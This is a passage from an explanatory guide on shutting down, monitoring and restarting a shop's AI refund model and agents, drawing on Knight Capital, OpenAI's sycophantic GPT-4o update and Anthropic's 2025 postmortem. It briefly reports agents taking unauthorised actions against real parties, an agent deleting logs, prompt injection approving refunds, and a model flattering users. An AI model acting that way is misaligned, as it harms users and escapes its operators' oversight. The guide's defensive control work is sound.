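Suppose a fault makes about 86 of the refund model's decisions wrong each hour, at a cost of $2,160. The rules would cost $360, so every hour of delay wastes $1,800:

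| Method | Delay | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deployment | 30 to 60 minutes | $900 to $1,800 |
| Runtime override | 2 to 5 minutes | $60 to $150 |
| Flag that servers poll every 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds | Up to $15 |

Switching from a deployment to an override saves most of the money, and going from an override to a flag saves at most another $150 per incident. If staff take half an hour to notice the fault, that half hour costs $900 whichever method they use. For a shop of this size, better monitoring may be worth more than faster propagation.

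To use GitLab's override, an engineer also needs access to Vault, which GitLab grants through the login provider Okta, and a working deployment system. GitLab warns engineers to rerun only the latest deployment, because an older one would bring back old code and might undo security fixes. A flag that running servers read for themselves avoids both deployment problems.

Very fast changes carry their own risk. Both of Cloudflare's outages in late 2025 began with a change that reached the whole network in seconds, and the second exposed a bug in how its software handled a kill switch. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages, checks the results as it goes and reverses any change that causes problems. A kill switch can't go through many stages, because losses grow in the meantime. Operators can keep it safe by making it very simple, with only a few permitted values, and by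 having servers ignore any update they can't read. They can also send "off" everywhere at once but release "on" in stages.

### The reused flag at Knight Capital

In 2012 a reused flag helped cost Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, more than $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

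One of Knight's programs split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the market had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers that ran the software and missed the last. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

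On the morning of 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, the server sent millions of child orders from 212 parent orders. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks and a loss of about $10 million a minute.

Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem while the program was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders kept arriving, and with the new code gone, those servers started running Power Peg too.

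Between about 8:01am and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm could automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit, but it had no similar control for this program. The SEC found that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

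### Naming, versioning and retiring flags

Most of the rules for flags follow from Knight's mistakes. The first is never to give an old flag a new meaning. If Knight had created a new flag, nothing on the eighth server would have linked that flag to Power Peg. The shop can keep a list of every flag name it has used and have its flag system reject repeats.

A flag's name should describe what happens when the flag is on. "Use refund model" is clear, but with "disable refund model: false" an engineer has to work out a double negative. The control panel should offer only names from the register, so that nobody can mistype a name and think they have turned the model off.

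Each server should report which version of the code it runs and which version of the switch it has read. Staff can then hold back a new flag until every server has code that supports it. If a server receives a value it doesn't recognise, it should raise an alarm and use the fixed rules.

Before a rollback, engineers need to check how the older code will handle the current settings. Suppose the shop's flag once had only the values "on" and "off", and a later release added "rules". The older code might treat anything other than "off" as "on". An engineer who set the flag to "rules" and then rolled back the release would turn the faulty model on again. To avoid this, the shop can save the settings with each release and test the older code with the current settings.

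To retire a flag, engineers should stop using it, delete the code it controls, confirm that the code is gone from every server, and only then remove the flag itself. Teams often put this off because the leftover code seems harmless. Uber built a tool called Piranha to reduce such leftovers, and *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (2026), a study of how flags accumulate, lists it among earlier work. Giving every temporary flag an expiry date also helps.

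Kill switches need an exemption from that clean-up, since a flag that nobody has touched for two years looks abandoned. The shop should mark them as permanent and give each one an owner. Like Power Peg, the fixed rules behind them are old code that seldom runs and that a single flag can start. When engineers move or change anything the rules rely on, such as the order records, they should retest the rules before the release.

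## Stopping agents and unfinished work

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example to pay a refund or send an e-mail. When an engineer turns off a model that only answers questions, the program discards any late answers and there is little to clean up. An agent may already have started processes in other systems, and these continue after it is turned off.

Suppose the shop replaces its refund model with an agent that decides each request, instructs the payment provider, updates the order record and e-mails the customer. An engineer then turns the model off. All of the following can continue:

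| What carries on | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued jobs | E-mails that the agent wrote are waiting for the mail program | Pausing the queue |
| Scheduled tasks | A job the agent set for Friday will close any return whose parcel hasn't arrived | Finding the job and disabling it |
| Open sessions | The agent is still logged in to the help-desk software | Ending the session in the help-desk software |
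| Sub-agents | A second agent, which the first one started, is checking photos of damaged goods with a different model | Stopping each sub-agent as well |
| Accepted instructions | The payment provider has a refund in its next batch | Asking the provider to cancel, if it still can |

The payment check from the previous section blocks refunds that the shop hasn't yet sent. It doesn't affect refunds that the provider has already accepted, or the e-mails. An opinion article in Gulf News points out that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

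The harness, which is the program that runs an agent and its tools, needs its own definition of "stopped". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) states that once the harness has accepted a stop, no tool may start and no request may go to the model. The harness must also withdraw any open request for human approval and stop the agent's helpers. Otherwise, a manager who clicks "approve" on an old message could set off a payment an hour after the shutdown. The paper also describes a fault in which a harness treated a stop that arrived during a wait between retries as a failure. Software that responds to failures by trying another model could then restart the work.

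### What the security agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without permission. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* connects the advice with a government-backed assessment in July, in which researchers found 19 instances, across 10 test runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. The worst was a failed attempt to attack an open-source software project. In a statement on such incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying on detecting them afterwards would not be enough.

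The NCSC advised that an operator should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the centre warned that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that operators may also need controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the centre wants agents, supporting systems and models to run separately where possible, which makes it easier to cut one off from another. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance, which will replace this advice.

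Six agencies had already published longer guidance in May. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has co-authors from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers three matters that bear on a shutdown:

- *Containment.* Operators should limit an agent's "blast radius", meaning how much it can damage if it fails. They should keep high-risk agents apart from other systems and give each agent only the access its task requires.
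- *Rollback.* Developers should keep earlier versions so that they can return an agent to behaviour they know to be good.
- *Human control.* People should be able to interrupt an agent during a task, and to audit and reverse its work afterwards. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

Rollback here mainly means restoring an earlier version of the agent. If the shop goes back to last week's version, the agent may make better decisions, but this won't reverse the refunds it has already paid. The agencies recommend that operators be able to reverse an agent's work but give little detail on how.

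The guidance is also more cautious than many businesses will want. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Letting an agent pay refunds without review would be hard to reconcile with this advice, unless the business capped the amounts.

The NCSC was more specific about authority in a blog post on the May guidance. The post, reprinted in New Business, advised organisations to decide who can stop an agent before they connect it to real systems or data, and to make sure those people are "empowered and incentivised" to intervene. An engineer who expects to be blamed for lost sales may hesitate to stop an agent even if she has the authority.

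The system also has to check that a stop command comes from one of those people. *The Law of Stop* describes agents that obeyed stop commands without verifying who sent them, which would let an outsider halt the service by sending a message. Stop commands should therefore go through an authenticated control that the agent cannot access.

### The order of steps

A shutdown of the refund agent could go as follows:

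1. Refuse new work. The switch sends new requests to the fixed rules, and staff pause the agent's queues and scheduled tasks.
2. Withdraw the right to act. Staff revoke the agent's credentials, end its sessions, and do the same for every sub-agent.
3. Cut the network routes from the agent to its tools and to the model.
4. Let safe steps finish and halt the others.
5. Preserve the logs.
6. Reconcile every action, which means comparing the agent's own record with the records of each system it acted on.

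Refusing new work comes first because the list of unfinished tasks would otherwise keep growing while staff dealt with it. The second and third steps overlap on purpose, because a system that checks permission only when an agent logs in will keep obeying it after staff revoke its credentials. The six agencies describe an attack in which a support-ticket agent keeps relying on an old decision to allow access, and the attacker moves on to the billing and refund agents. Cutting the network stops the support-ticket agent even if the old permission is still in force. If staff suspect an attack, they should revoke credentials and cut the network at the same time.

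Staff need to protect the logs before anyone restarts or deletes a machine, because some hosting systems erase a machine's disk when it shuts down. In another of the six agencies' examples, an employee tells an agent that installs security patches to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes them. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. Turner reports that the NCSC wants operators to keep the agent's transcripts and records of its network traffic, and to make them immutable where possible.

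### When to let a step finish

An immediate halt is more dangerous than a short delay when a half-finished step does more harm than a finished one. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer and then marks the order as refunded. If the shop halts the agent between the two, the order won't show the refund. Rule 1 of the fallback, which refuses duplicate claims, then won't block a second claim, and the shop may pay twice. It would be worse to halt an agent that is replacing a company's firewall rules after it has deleted the old ones but before it has written the new ones. That could leave the network either open to everyone or closed to everyone.

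Letting the current step finish is reasonable if it is short and its remaining actions are already fixed. The software can finish updating the order record, for example, because it already has the order number and the amount, but deciding what to write to an angry customer would require the model again. If an attacker may be steering the agent, or if each further action does irreversible harm, staff should halt everything immediately and repair any damage from the interruption later. MuleSoft sells an agent kill switch for such cases, with a "hard stop" that cuts traffic immediately.

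*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build controls to slow, pause, isolate and finally terminate an agent, and that operators match the response to the severity of the problem. For example, a shop might slow its agent to ten payments an hour while staff look into a suspicious refund.

After the shop revokes the agent's credentials and cuts its network, a small program that contains no model can finish the step the agent had started. The program has its own credentials, which allow it only to complete order records. It should also have a time limit of, say, 30 seconds, after which it stops and puts any unfinished order on a list for staff.

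### Short-lived credentials

An agent's credentials are the passwords, keys and open sessions that let it use other systems. Turner reports that the NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. If the refund agent and the warehouse software share an account, revoking it stops both. The NCSC also suggests using a proxy, a program between the agent and the outside system, to add the credential to each request. The agent then never holds a key that it could copy or pass to a sub-agent, and staff can withdraw its access in one place.

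Like the gateway's expiring keys, short-lived credentials lapse even if staff can't revoke them, but an agent can still do a lot before they expire. If nothing else stopped it, an agent settling 800 requests an hour could settle another 200 before a 15-minute credential expired. A five-minute credential would reduce that to about 67, but the shop would have to renew it 12 times an hour. A credential can also expire halfway through a task, between the payment and the order record.

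Expiry also doesn't affect work that the agent has already handed over. Zhu and Wang point out that revoking a credential doesn't settle the actions that other systems accepted under it, or deal with the sub-agents and triggers that came from it. Asking those systems to cancel may not be enough either. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. According to *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), cancellation under MCP depends on the tool complying and doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

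### Idempotency keys

When a connection drops, the shop can't tell whether the payment provider received the instruction. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error from a remote system doesn't prove that nothing happened. The provider may have paid the customer before its reply was lost.

An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to an action so that the receiver performs it only once and returns the first result if the same key arrives again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time, so that attempts made close together get the same key. But a replacement agent, or the same agent an hour later, could calculate a different key for the same refund, so the shop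 should save each key before the first attempt and reuse it for later ones.

Idempotency keys prevent repeated actions only if the receiving system supports them, and some systems don't. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), which studies how agents come to repeat actions, describes a tool that posts to four social networks, of which only Mastodon supports the key. A retry would publish the post twice on the other three. Receiving systems may also keep keys for only a limited time. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) recognises duplicates for 24 hours by default, so a payment that staff retry two days after a shutdown could go through again.

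Staff can't safely find out what happened by resending an instruction with its key. If the first instruction never arrived, the provider will make the payment now, even if the agent's decision was wrong. Staff should first look up the payment in the provider's records, which changes nothing. A missing record doesn't immediately prove that the payment wasn't made, because some systems take time to show new entries. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* reports that a new post on Weibo can take three minutes to appear.

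### Compensating transactions

Once staff know what an agent did, they may want to undo it. Software can restore a file or a database entry on the shop's own machines if it kept the earlier version. It can't take back a sent e-mail or a completed payment. It can only make up for these with a further action, such as sending a correction or asking the customer to return the money. Engineers call this a compensating transaction.

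The idea goes back to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, who called a chain of such transactions a saga. Each step has a matching action that compensates for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a version for agents that prepares the compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. Suppose the refund agent has added a returned coat to the shop's stock, paid the customer and e-mailed her. To compensate, the shop would send a correction, ask for the money back, then take the coat out of stock.

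Each compensating action can itself fail. The customer may refuse to repay, or another customer may already have bought the coat. The shop has also just taken away the agent's permission to act, so a separate program or a member of staff has to carry out the compensation. SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the compensating actions. An operator who has turned the model off because it made bad decisions shouldn't trust it to plan the repairs, so engineers should write and review these actions beforehand.

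Few systems for agents offer a way to undo unfinished work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some kind of rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

Delaying an agent's outside actions often works better than compensating for them afterwards. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which software can roll back, from outside effects, which it must delay, audit or compensate for. If the shop held every e-mail for ten minutes before sending it, about 133 would be waiting at any time, and staff could delete them all when they stopped the agent. But customers would get their answers ten minutes later, even on ordinary days.

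### Forty payments in progress

Suppose the shop stops the refund agent because it has started approving refunds that customers aren't owed. The agent's record lists 40 payments as in progress. Staff look them up with the payment provider and find that 25 are complete and 10 are pending. They can't yet tell what happened to the other 5, because the connection dropped before the provider replied.

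| Group | Action | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 complete | Don't pay again. Correct the order records, then check whether the shop owed each refund | The provider's payment number and a final status of "paid", with the right customer and amount |
| 10 pending | Check each refund before the provider's deadline. Leave the correct ones and cancel the rest | The provider's deadline, the order record, and a final status of "paid" or "cancelled" for each |
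| 5 unknown | Neither repeat nor write off. Search the provider's records by key and order number | A matching payment, or the provider's confirmation that it has none and will not make one later |

If 3 of the 25 completed refunds are wrong, the shop can ask those customers to repay, but at $25 each it may be cheaper to accept the loss.

An employee who handles 12 requests an hour can check the 10 pending payments in 50 minutes. If one is wrong, she asks the provider to cancel it and waits for a final status, because an acknowledgement means only that the provider received her request. If the payment goes out before it can be cancelled, she moves it to the complete group. If an attacker was steering the agent, the shop should instead try to cancel all 10 payments at once and check them afterwards, because delaying 10 legitimate refunds costs only $5 an hour, at $0.50 per customer.

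The search finds that 3 of the 5 unknown payments are complete and 1 is pending. Staff move these to those groups and check them in the same way. The provider has no record of the last one, so staff search again after the provider's stated delay, then ask it to confirm that it never received the instruction. If it can't, they can wait for its daily statement. If there is an even chance that the first payment went through and a duplicate costs $25, paying again costs $12.50 on average. Making the customer wait 25 hours costs the same, so waiting a day for the statement is slightly cheaper. If the provider confirms that it never received the instruction, the request goes to the fixed rules like any new one. Any payment that follows should carry the original key if the provider still recognises it, in case the lost instruction turns up.

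If the newly found pending payment is also correct, the provider makes 38 of the 40 payments, cancels one and never receives the other. Staff still have to compare the order records and e-mails with that result, because the customer whose refund they cancelled may already have a message promising it.

They should also correct the agent's list before anyone restarts the agent. If the list still shows 40 payments in progress, the agent might try to make them again. The list also has to give the real reason for each outcome. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a fault in which a stop closed an open approval request and the harness sent the model the message "denied, do not retry". A refund agent that read this later could turn down a customer whose request no one had refused.

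## Deciding when to switch the model off and on

Turning off a sound model wastes money, and leaving a faulty one on can waste more. The person deciding rarely knows for certain whether the model is faulty. The refund model normally gets eight cases an hour wrong, so when a manager sees a wrong refund, it could be one of the usual eight or the start of a fault.

### Signals for an immediate stop

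A signal is stronger evidence of a fault the less often a sound model would produce it. One more ordinary mistake from the refund model is weak evidence. But a sound model should never e-mail a customer's bank details to a stranger, so a single case is strong evidence, and the shop shouldn't wait for another.

| Signal | Example | Is one event enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or delay | Calls fail or take 30 seconds | No. A circuit breaker counts the failures |
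| Invalid output | The model approves a refund larger than the payment | No. The program rejects that answer, and staff watch the rate |
| Errors in checked samples | Staff find two wrong decisions in 50 | No. Staff need a statistical test |
| User complaints | Customers say the model refused valid claims | No, unless a complaint reports severe harm |
| Security event | Hidden text in a request made the model approve it | Yes, until staff know how far the attack reaches |
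| Harmful action | The model sends bank details to a stranger | Yes |
| Cost | The provider's charges triple in an hour | Only if they pass a limit that the shop has already set |
| Notice from a provider or regulator | A letter orders the firm to stop using the model | Yes, if it demands a stop. News of an update calls for extra checks |

Complaints reveal only some mistakes. A customer whose valid claim the model rejects may complain, but one who gets money she isn't owed has no reason to, so complaints would fall if a fault made the model approve everything.

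Hospitals would face a similar gap if they let AI clear normal X-rays with no radiologist involved. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that waiting for reports of harm is probably not enough, because people report few of the problems that occur with medical devices. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the tool has cleared.

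The shop can check its refund model in the same way. Its staff have time to settle 40 more requests an hour at five minutes each, which gives them 200 minutes for checking. If checking one of the model's decisions takes four minutes, they can check 50 an hour. They should choose the decisions at random, because a sample of complaints or large refunds wouldn't show the overall error rate.

A program can also check for model changes that a provider hasn't announced. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Each request asked for a single token (a word or part of one), and the researchers tracked the probabilities returned with it. They put the cost at 14 cents a year, against $146 and $332 for two other methods. A change in the model is not necessarily a fault, so when the program detects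 one, staff should check more of the model's decisions before switching it off.

Automatic measures of quality are also easy to run, but they can be misleading. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments in which two such measures rose while GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell. The model's replies became more similar and stayed coherent as it failed, so an alarm triggered by a drop in these measures would not have gone off.

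### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had good test results, but it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), pre-release tests of a model update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision.

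One change in the update trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this may have helped make the model too agreeable, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The trial before release also measured users' approval, so it was poorly suited to detecting this problem. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it judged its model by customer satisfaction, which would probably rise if the model approved refunds that customers weren't owed.

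OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

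### The expected-loss rule

The shop can compare the cost of leaving the model on with the cost of turning it off. Suppose it suspects a fault that would make 15% of the model's decisions wrong:

| Path | Wrong decisions an hour | Cost an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model, 1% wrong | 8 | $200 |
| Faulty model, 15% wrong | 120 | $3,000 |
| Fallback | Ignored here | $1,200 |

During a shutdown of two and a half hours, falling back on the four basic rules costs an average of roughly $1,200 an hour because customers have to wait. The model makes 800 decisions an hour and each mistake costs $25, so each percentage point of error costs $200 an hour. The model therefore costs as much as the fallback when it gets 6% of its decisions wrong.

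Staff seldom know the error rate. Suppose the model can be in only two states, sound or faulty, and call the probability of a fault *p*. Leaving the model on costs an average of

200 × (1 − *p*) + 3,000 × *p* = 200 + 2,800*p*

dollars an hour. Turning it off costs $1,200 in either state. Turning it off is cheaper when 200 + 2,800*p* is more than 1,200, which means when *p* is above 1,000/2,800, or about 36%.

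A faulty model left running costs the shop $1,800 an hour, while a needless shutdown costs $1,000 an hour, so the shop should sometimes turn off a model that is probably sound.

The risk of one severe harm can lower the threshold much further. Suppose a faulty model also has a 1% chance each hour of leaking customers' bank details, which would cost the shop $2 million. This adds $20,000 an hour to the average cost of a fault, and the threshold falls to 1,000/22,800, or about 4.4%. The $2 million is a guess, and some firms won't accept any price for an injury or a death. Those firms can decide beforehand to switch the model off at any credible sign of such harm because, unlike a shutdown, it can't be reversed.

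A good fallback also lowers the threshold, so a firm that has one can stop its model on much weaker evidence. For a longer stop, the shop would add the rule that approves refunds of $20 or less, which cuts the fallback's cost to $360 an hour. The break-even error rate then drops to 1.8%, and the shop should turn the model off once *p* passes 160/2,800, or about 6%.

To estimate *p*, staff can start with a rough guess and adjust it after each check. The faulty model gets 15% of decisions wrong and the sound one 1%, so each wrong decision they find multiplies the odds of a fault by 15. Each correct decision multiplies them by 0.85/0.99, or about 0.86. Suppose the provider has just updated the model, and staff put the chance that the update is faulty at 1%. If the first decision they check is wrong, the probability rises to 13%. If the next is wrong too, it rises to 69%, well above the threshold.

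### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

Staff need to keep repeating this calculation, because a fault can start at any time. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a running total of the evidence that something has changed. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the frequent use of CUSUM to monitor surgeons.

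CUSUM replaces the multiplication with addition by taking logarithms. Each check changes the total *W* as follows:

*W* = max(0, previous *W* + score)

A wrong decision adds ln(0.15/0.01), or +2.71, to the total, and a correct one adds ln(0.85/0.99), or −0.15. The total never falls below zero. Otherwise, a month of correct decisions would build up a large negative total, and the wrong decisions from a new fault would have to cancel it before anyone noticed the fault.

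The shop sets an alarm level of 5. Suppose the total starts at zero and staff find a wrong decision, then two correct ones, then another wrong one. The total goes to 2.71, 2.56, 2.40 and 5.11, which sets off the alarm. If staff had found three correct decisions between the two wrong ones, the total would have reached only 4.96.

A faulty model adds an average of 0.15 × 2.71 − 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.277, per check, so reaching 5 takes about 18 checks. At 50 checks an hour, the shop detects a rise from 1% to 15% in about 22 minutes. The setting then takes a little longer to reach every server.

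Smaller changes take much longer to detect. To look for a rise from 1% to 3%, the shop would score each wrong decision +1.10 and each correct one −0.02. A model that errs 3% of the time adds only 0.013 per check on average, so an alarm takes about 380 checks, or 7 to 8 hours. The scores designed for 15% would be bad at detecting a rise to 3%, because their total tends to fall whenever the true error rate is below about 5%. The shop can calculate both totals from the same checks.

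A slow alarm matters less for a small fault. At 3%, the model costs $600 an hour, still half what the four basic rules cost. The shop could leave the model on and look for the cause during the day, unless it is willing to approve small refunds automatically.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reviews proofs that CUSUM detects a change almost as quickly as any method can for a given rate of false alarms. It contrasts CUSUM with the older Shewhart chart, which uses only the latest observation or batch. The classical proofs assume that the observations are independent and that engineers know what both normal and faulty behaviour look like.

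Software that uses a language model often violates the first of these assumptions. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops, so one output can influence the next. In the refund service, one wrong delivery date in a product record might cause ten wrong decisions in a row, which CUSUM would count as ten separate pieces of evidence against the model. Choosing decisions at random from the whole hour reduces this problem.

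The normal error rate may also vary with the kind of request. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* tested charts meant to give one false alarm per 400 normal observations. When the mix of cases varied, the standard chart gave a false alarm roughly every 270 observations in some simulations, while a chart that adjusted for the mix stayed close to 400. After Christmas, when more customers return gifts without proof of purchase, the refund model might get 2% of decisions wrong even when it is working properly. The shop can allow for this by scoring difficult requests against a higher normal error rate.

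A second model can help when staff can't check enough decisions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes combining a limited number of human labels with labels from another model. In a test where a small model was given harder questions partway through, this method significantly shortened the average time to an alarm. More accurate labelling models produced tighter estimates. But the second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

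### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

Some faults affect so few answers that random checks are unlikely to find them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the company's systems that made some of Claude's answers worse.

On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

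The other two faults came from software that Anthropic deployed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other could make a model drop the most probable next word from consideration.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. It began investigating late that month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It withdrew the change that caused the stray characters on 2 September and deployed a fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September. It addressed the word-selection fault one model at a time between 4 and 12 September. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

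Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

A customer's random checks wouldn't have done much better at first. Suppose the refund shop had used Sonnet 4, and the misdirection had made a tenth of the affected decisions wrong. When it affected 0.8% of requests, the shop's error rate would have risen from 1% to 1.08%. Even a CUSUM designed for exactly that change would have needed about 159,000 checks to detect it, or more than four months at 50 checks an hour. When it affected 16% of requests, the error rate would have reached 2.6%, and detection would have taken about 11 hours.

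On these assumptions the shop would have been right to leave the model on. The fault would have cost an extra $16 an hour at first and $320 an hour at its worst, much less than switching to the basic rules. But these figures are averages. In Anthropic's case, some users were affected much more than others because its system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server. A firm with a few large customers should track errors for each of them as well as overall.

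The stray characters would have been much easier to catch, because a simple program can scan every answer for them. If they appeared in one answer in 1,000, a program scanning all 800 answers an hour would find one in about 75 minutes on average, while staff checking 50 an hour would take 20 hours. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### False alarms and automatic triggers

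A lower alarm level detects faults sooner but gives more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which a very small change begins at observation 500. CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later with an alarm level of 2, but gives a false alarm at observation 112 with a level of 1.

In theory, an alarm level of *b* guarantees an average of at least e^*b* checks between false alarms. For the shop's level of 5, that is about 148 checks, or three hours. The guarantee is conservative. With the scores for a 15% fault and a sound model that errs on exactly 1% of decisions, false alarms would come about 2,600 checks apart, or roughly every two days.

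False alarms are still too frequent for an automatic shutdown. If a real fault starts once every 1,000 hours, the shop gets about 19 false alarms for each real one, so only about 5% of alarms are real. Raising the level to 8 reduces false alarms to about one every 50 days, and slightly more than half of alarms are then real. Detecting a 15% fault takes about 29 checks instead of 18, and the extra 13 minutes cost about $400 for each real fault.

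The shop can use both levels, with 5 as a warning and 8 as a stop. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI tools for examining tissue samples, similarly recommends defined warning and stop thresholds that trigger an investigation, or a temporary suspension if safety is at risk.

After a warning, ten staff could check 50 recent decisions in 20 minutes. They should turn the model off if they find three or more mistakes. A sound model has a 1.4% chance of making that many, while a model with a 15% error rate has a 98.6% chance. The check takes half the staff away from customers, but on these figures it happens only about once every two days.

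Whether the stop at level 8 should be automatic depends partly on how quickly a person can reverse it. Suppose an engineer takes 15 minutes to respond at night. If the fault is real, an automatic stop saves $450 in that time. If the alarm is false and she can turn the model back on as soon as she has looked, the stop costs at most $250. The automatic stop is then worthwhile when more than 36% of alarms are real, the same threshold as before. But if the shop requires a long series of tests before turning the model back on, and the model stays off for two and a half hours, a false alarm costs $2,500. About 85% of alarms would then have to be real for the automatic stop to be worthwhile.

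A program should act alone on signals it can measure directly, such as failed calls, invalid answers and spending limits. People have to judge complaints, legal notices and the kind of unease that OpenAI's testers reported. The hospital team in *State of the AI*, which monitors AI tools for radiology, divides the work similarly. Software e-mails technical staff about failures and high memory use, while people report other problems through support tickets. Every week, the team checks charts for trends that are hard to see day to day.

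Fraudsters who prefer the fixed rules may also try to set off an automatic trigger, so the shop should limit how much any single customer can contribute to the total.

### The sepsis model at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off alerts from an AI model after nurses said there were too many. The model was the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical software company Epic Systems. According to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, it scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in the next six hours. The hospital set it to send an alert at a score of 6.

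In their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data the model receives in use. Many COVID-19 patients had fevers without the bacterial infections that the model associated with fever. The hospital's committee for clinical AI, whose chair co-wrote the letter, decided to deactivate the model.

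A later study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), measured the increase by comparing the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

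The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain why a larger share of them set off alerts. The hospital may therefore have turned off a model that was still fairly accurate.

The decision could still be right, because even a correct alert does little good if no nurse has time to respond. Wong and colleagues also note that many hospitals' procedures for these alerts assume bacterial sepsis. The expected-loss rule should count the time staff spend on a model's output as part of the loss from leaving it on. A hospital can also count alerts per patient automatically each day, without waiting to learn which patients had sepsis.

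Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays across four US health systems. The new version's performance varied widely between institutions, and it still produced many alerts, only a small share of which were correct. The study recommends that hospitals test the model on their own patients, so a hospital that turned off the old version shouldn't rely on the vendor's update alone.

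### Evidence for turning the model back on

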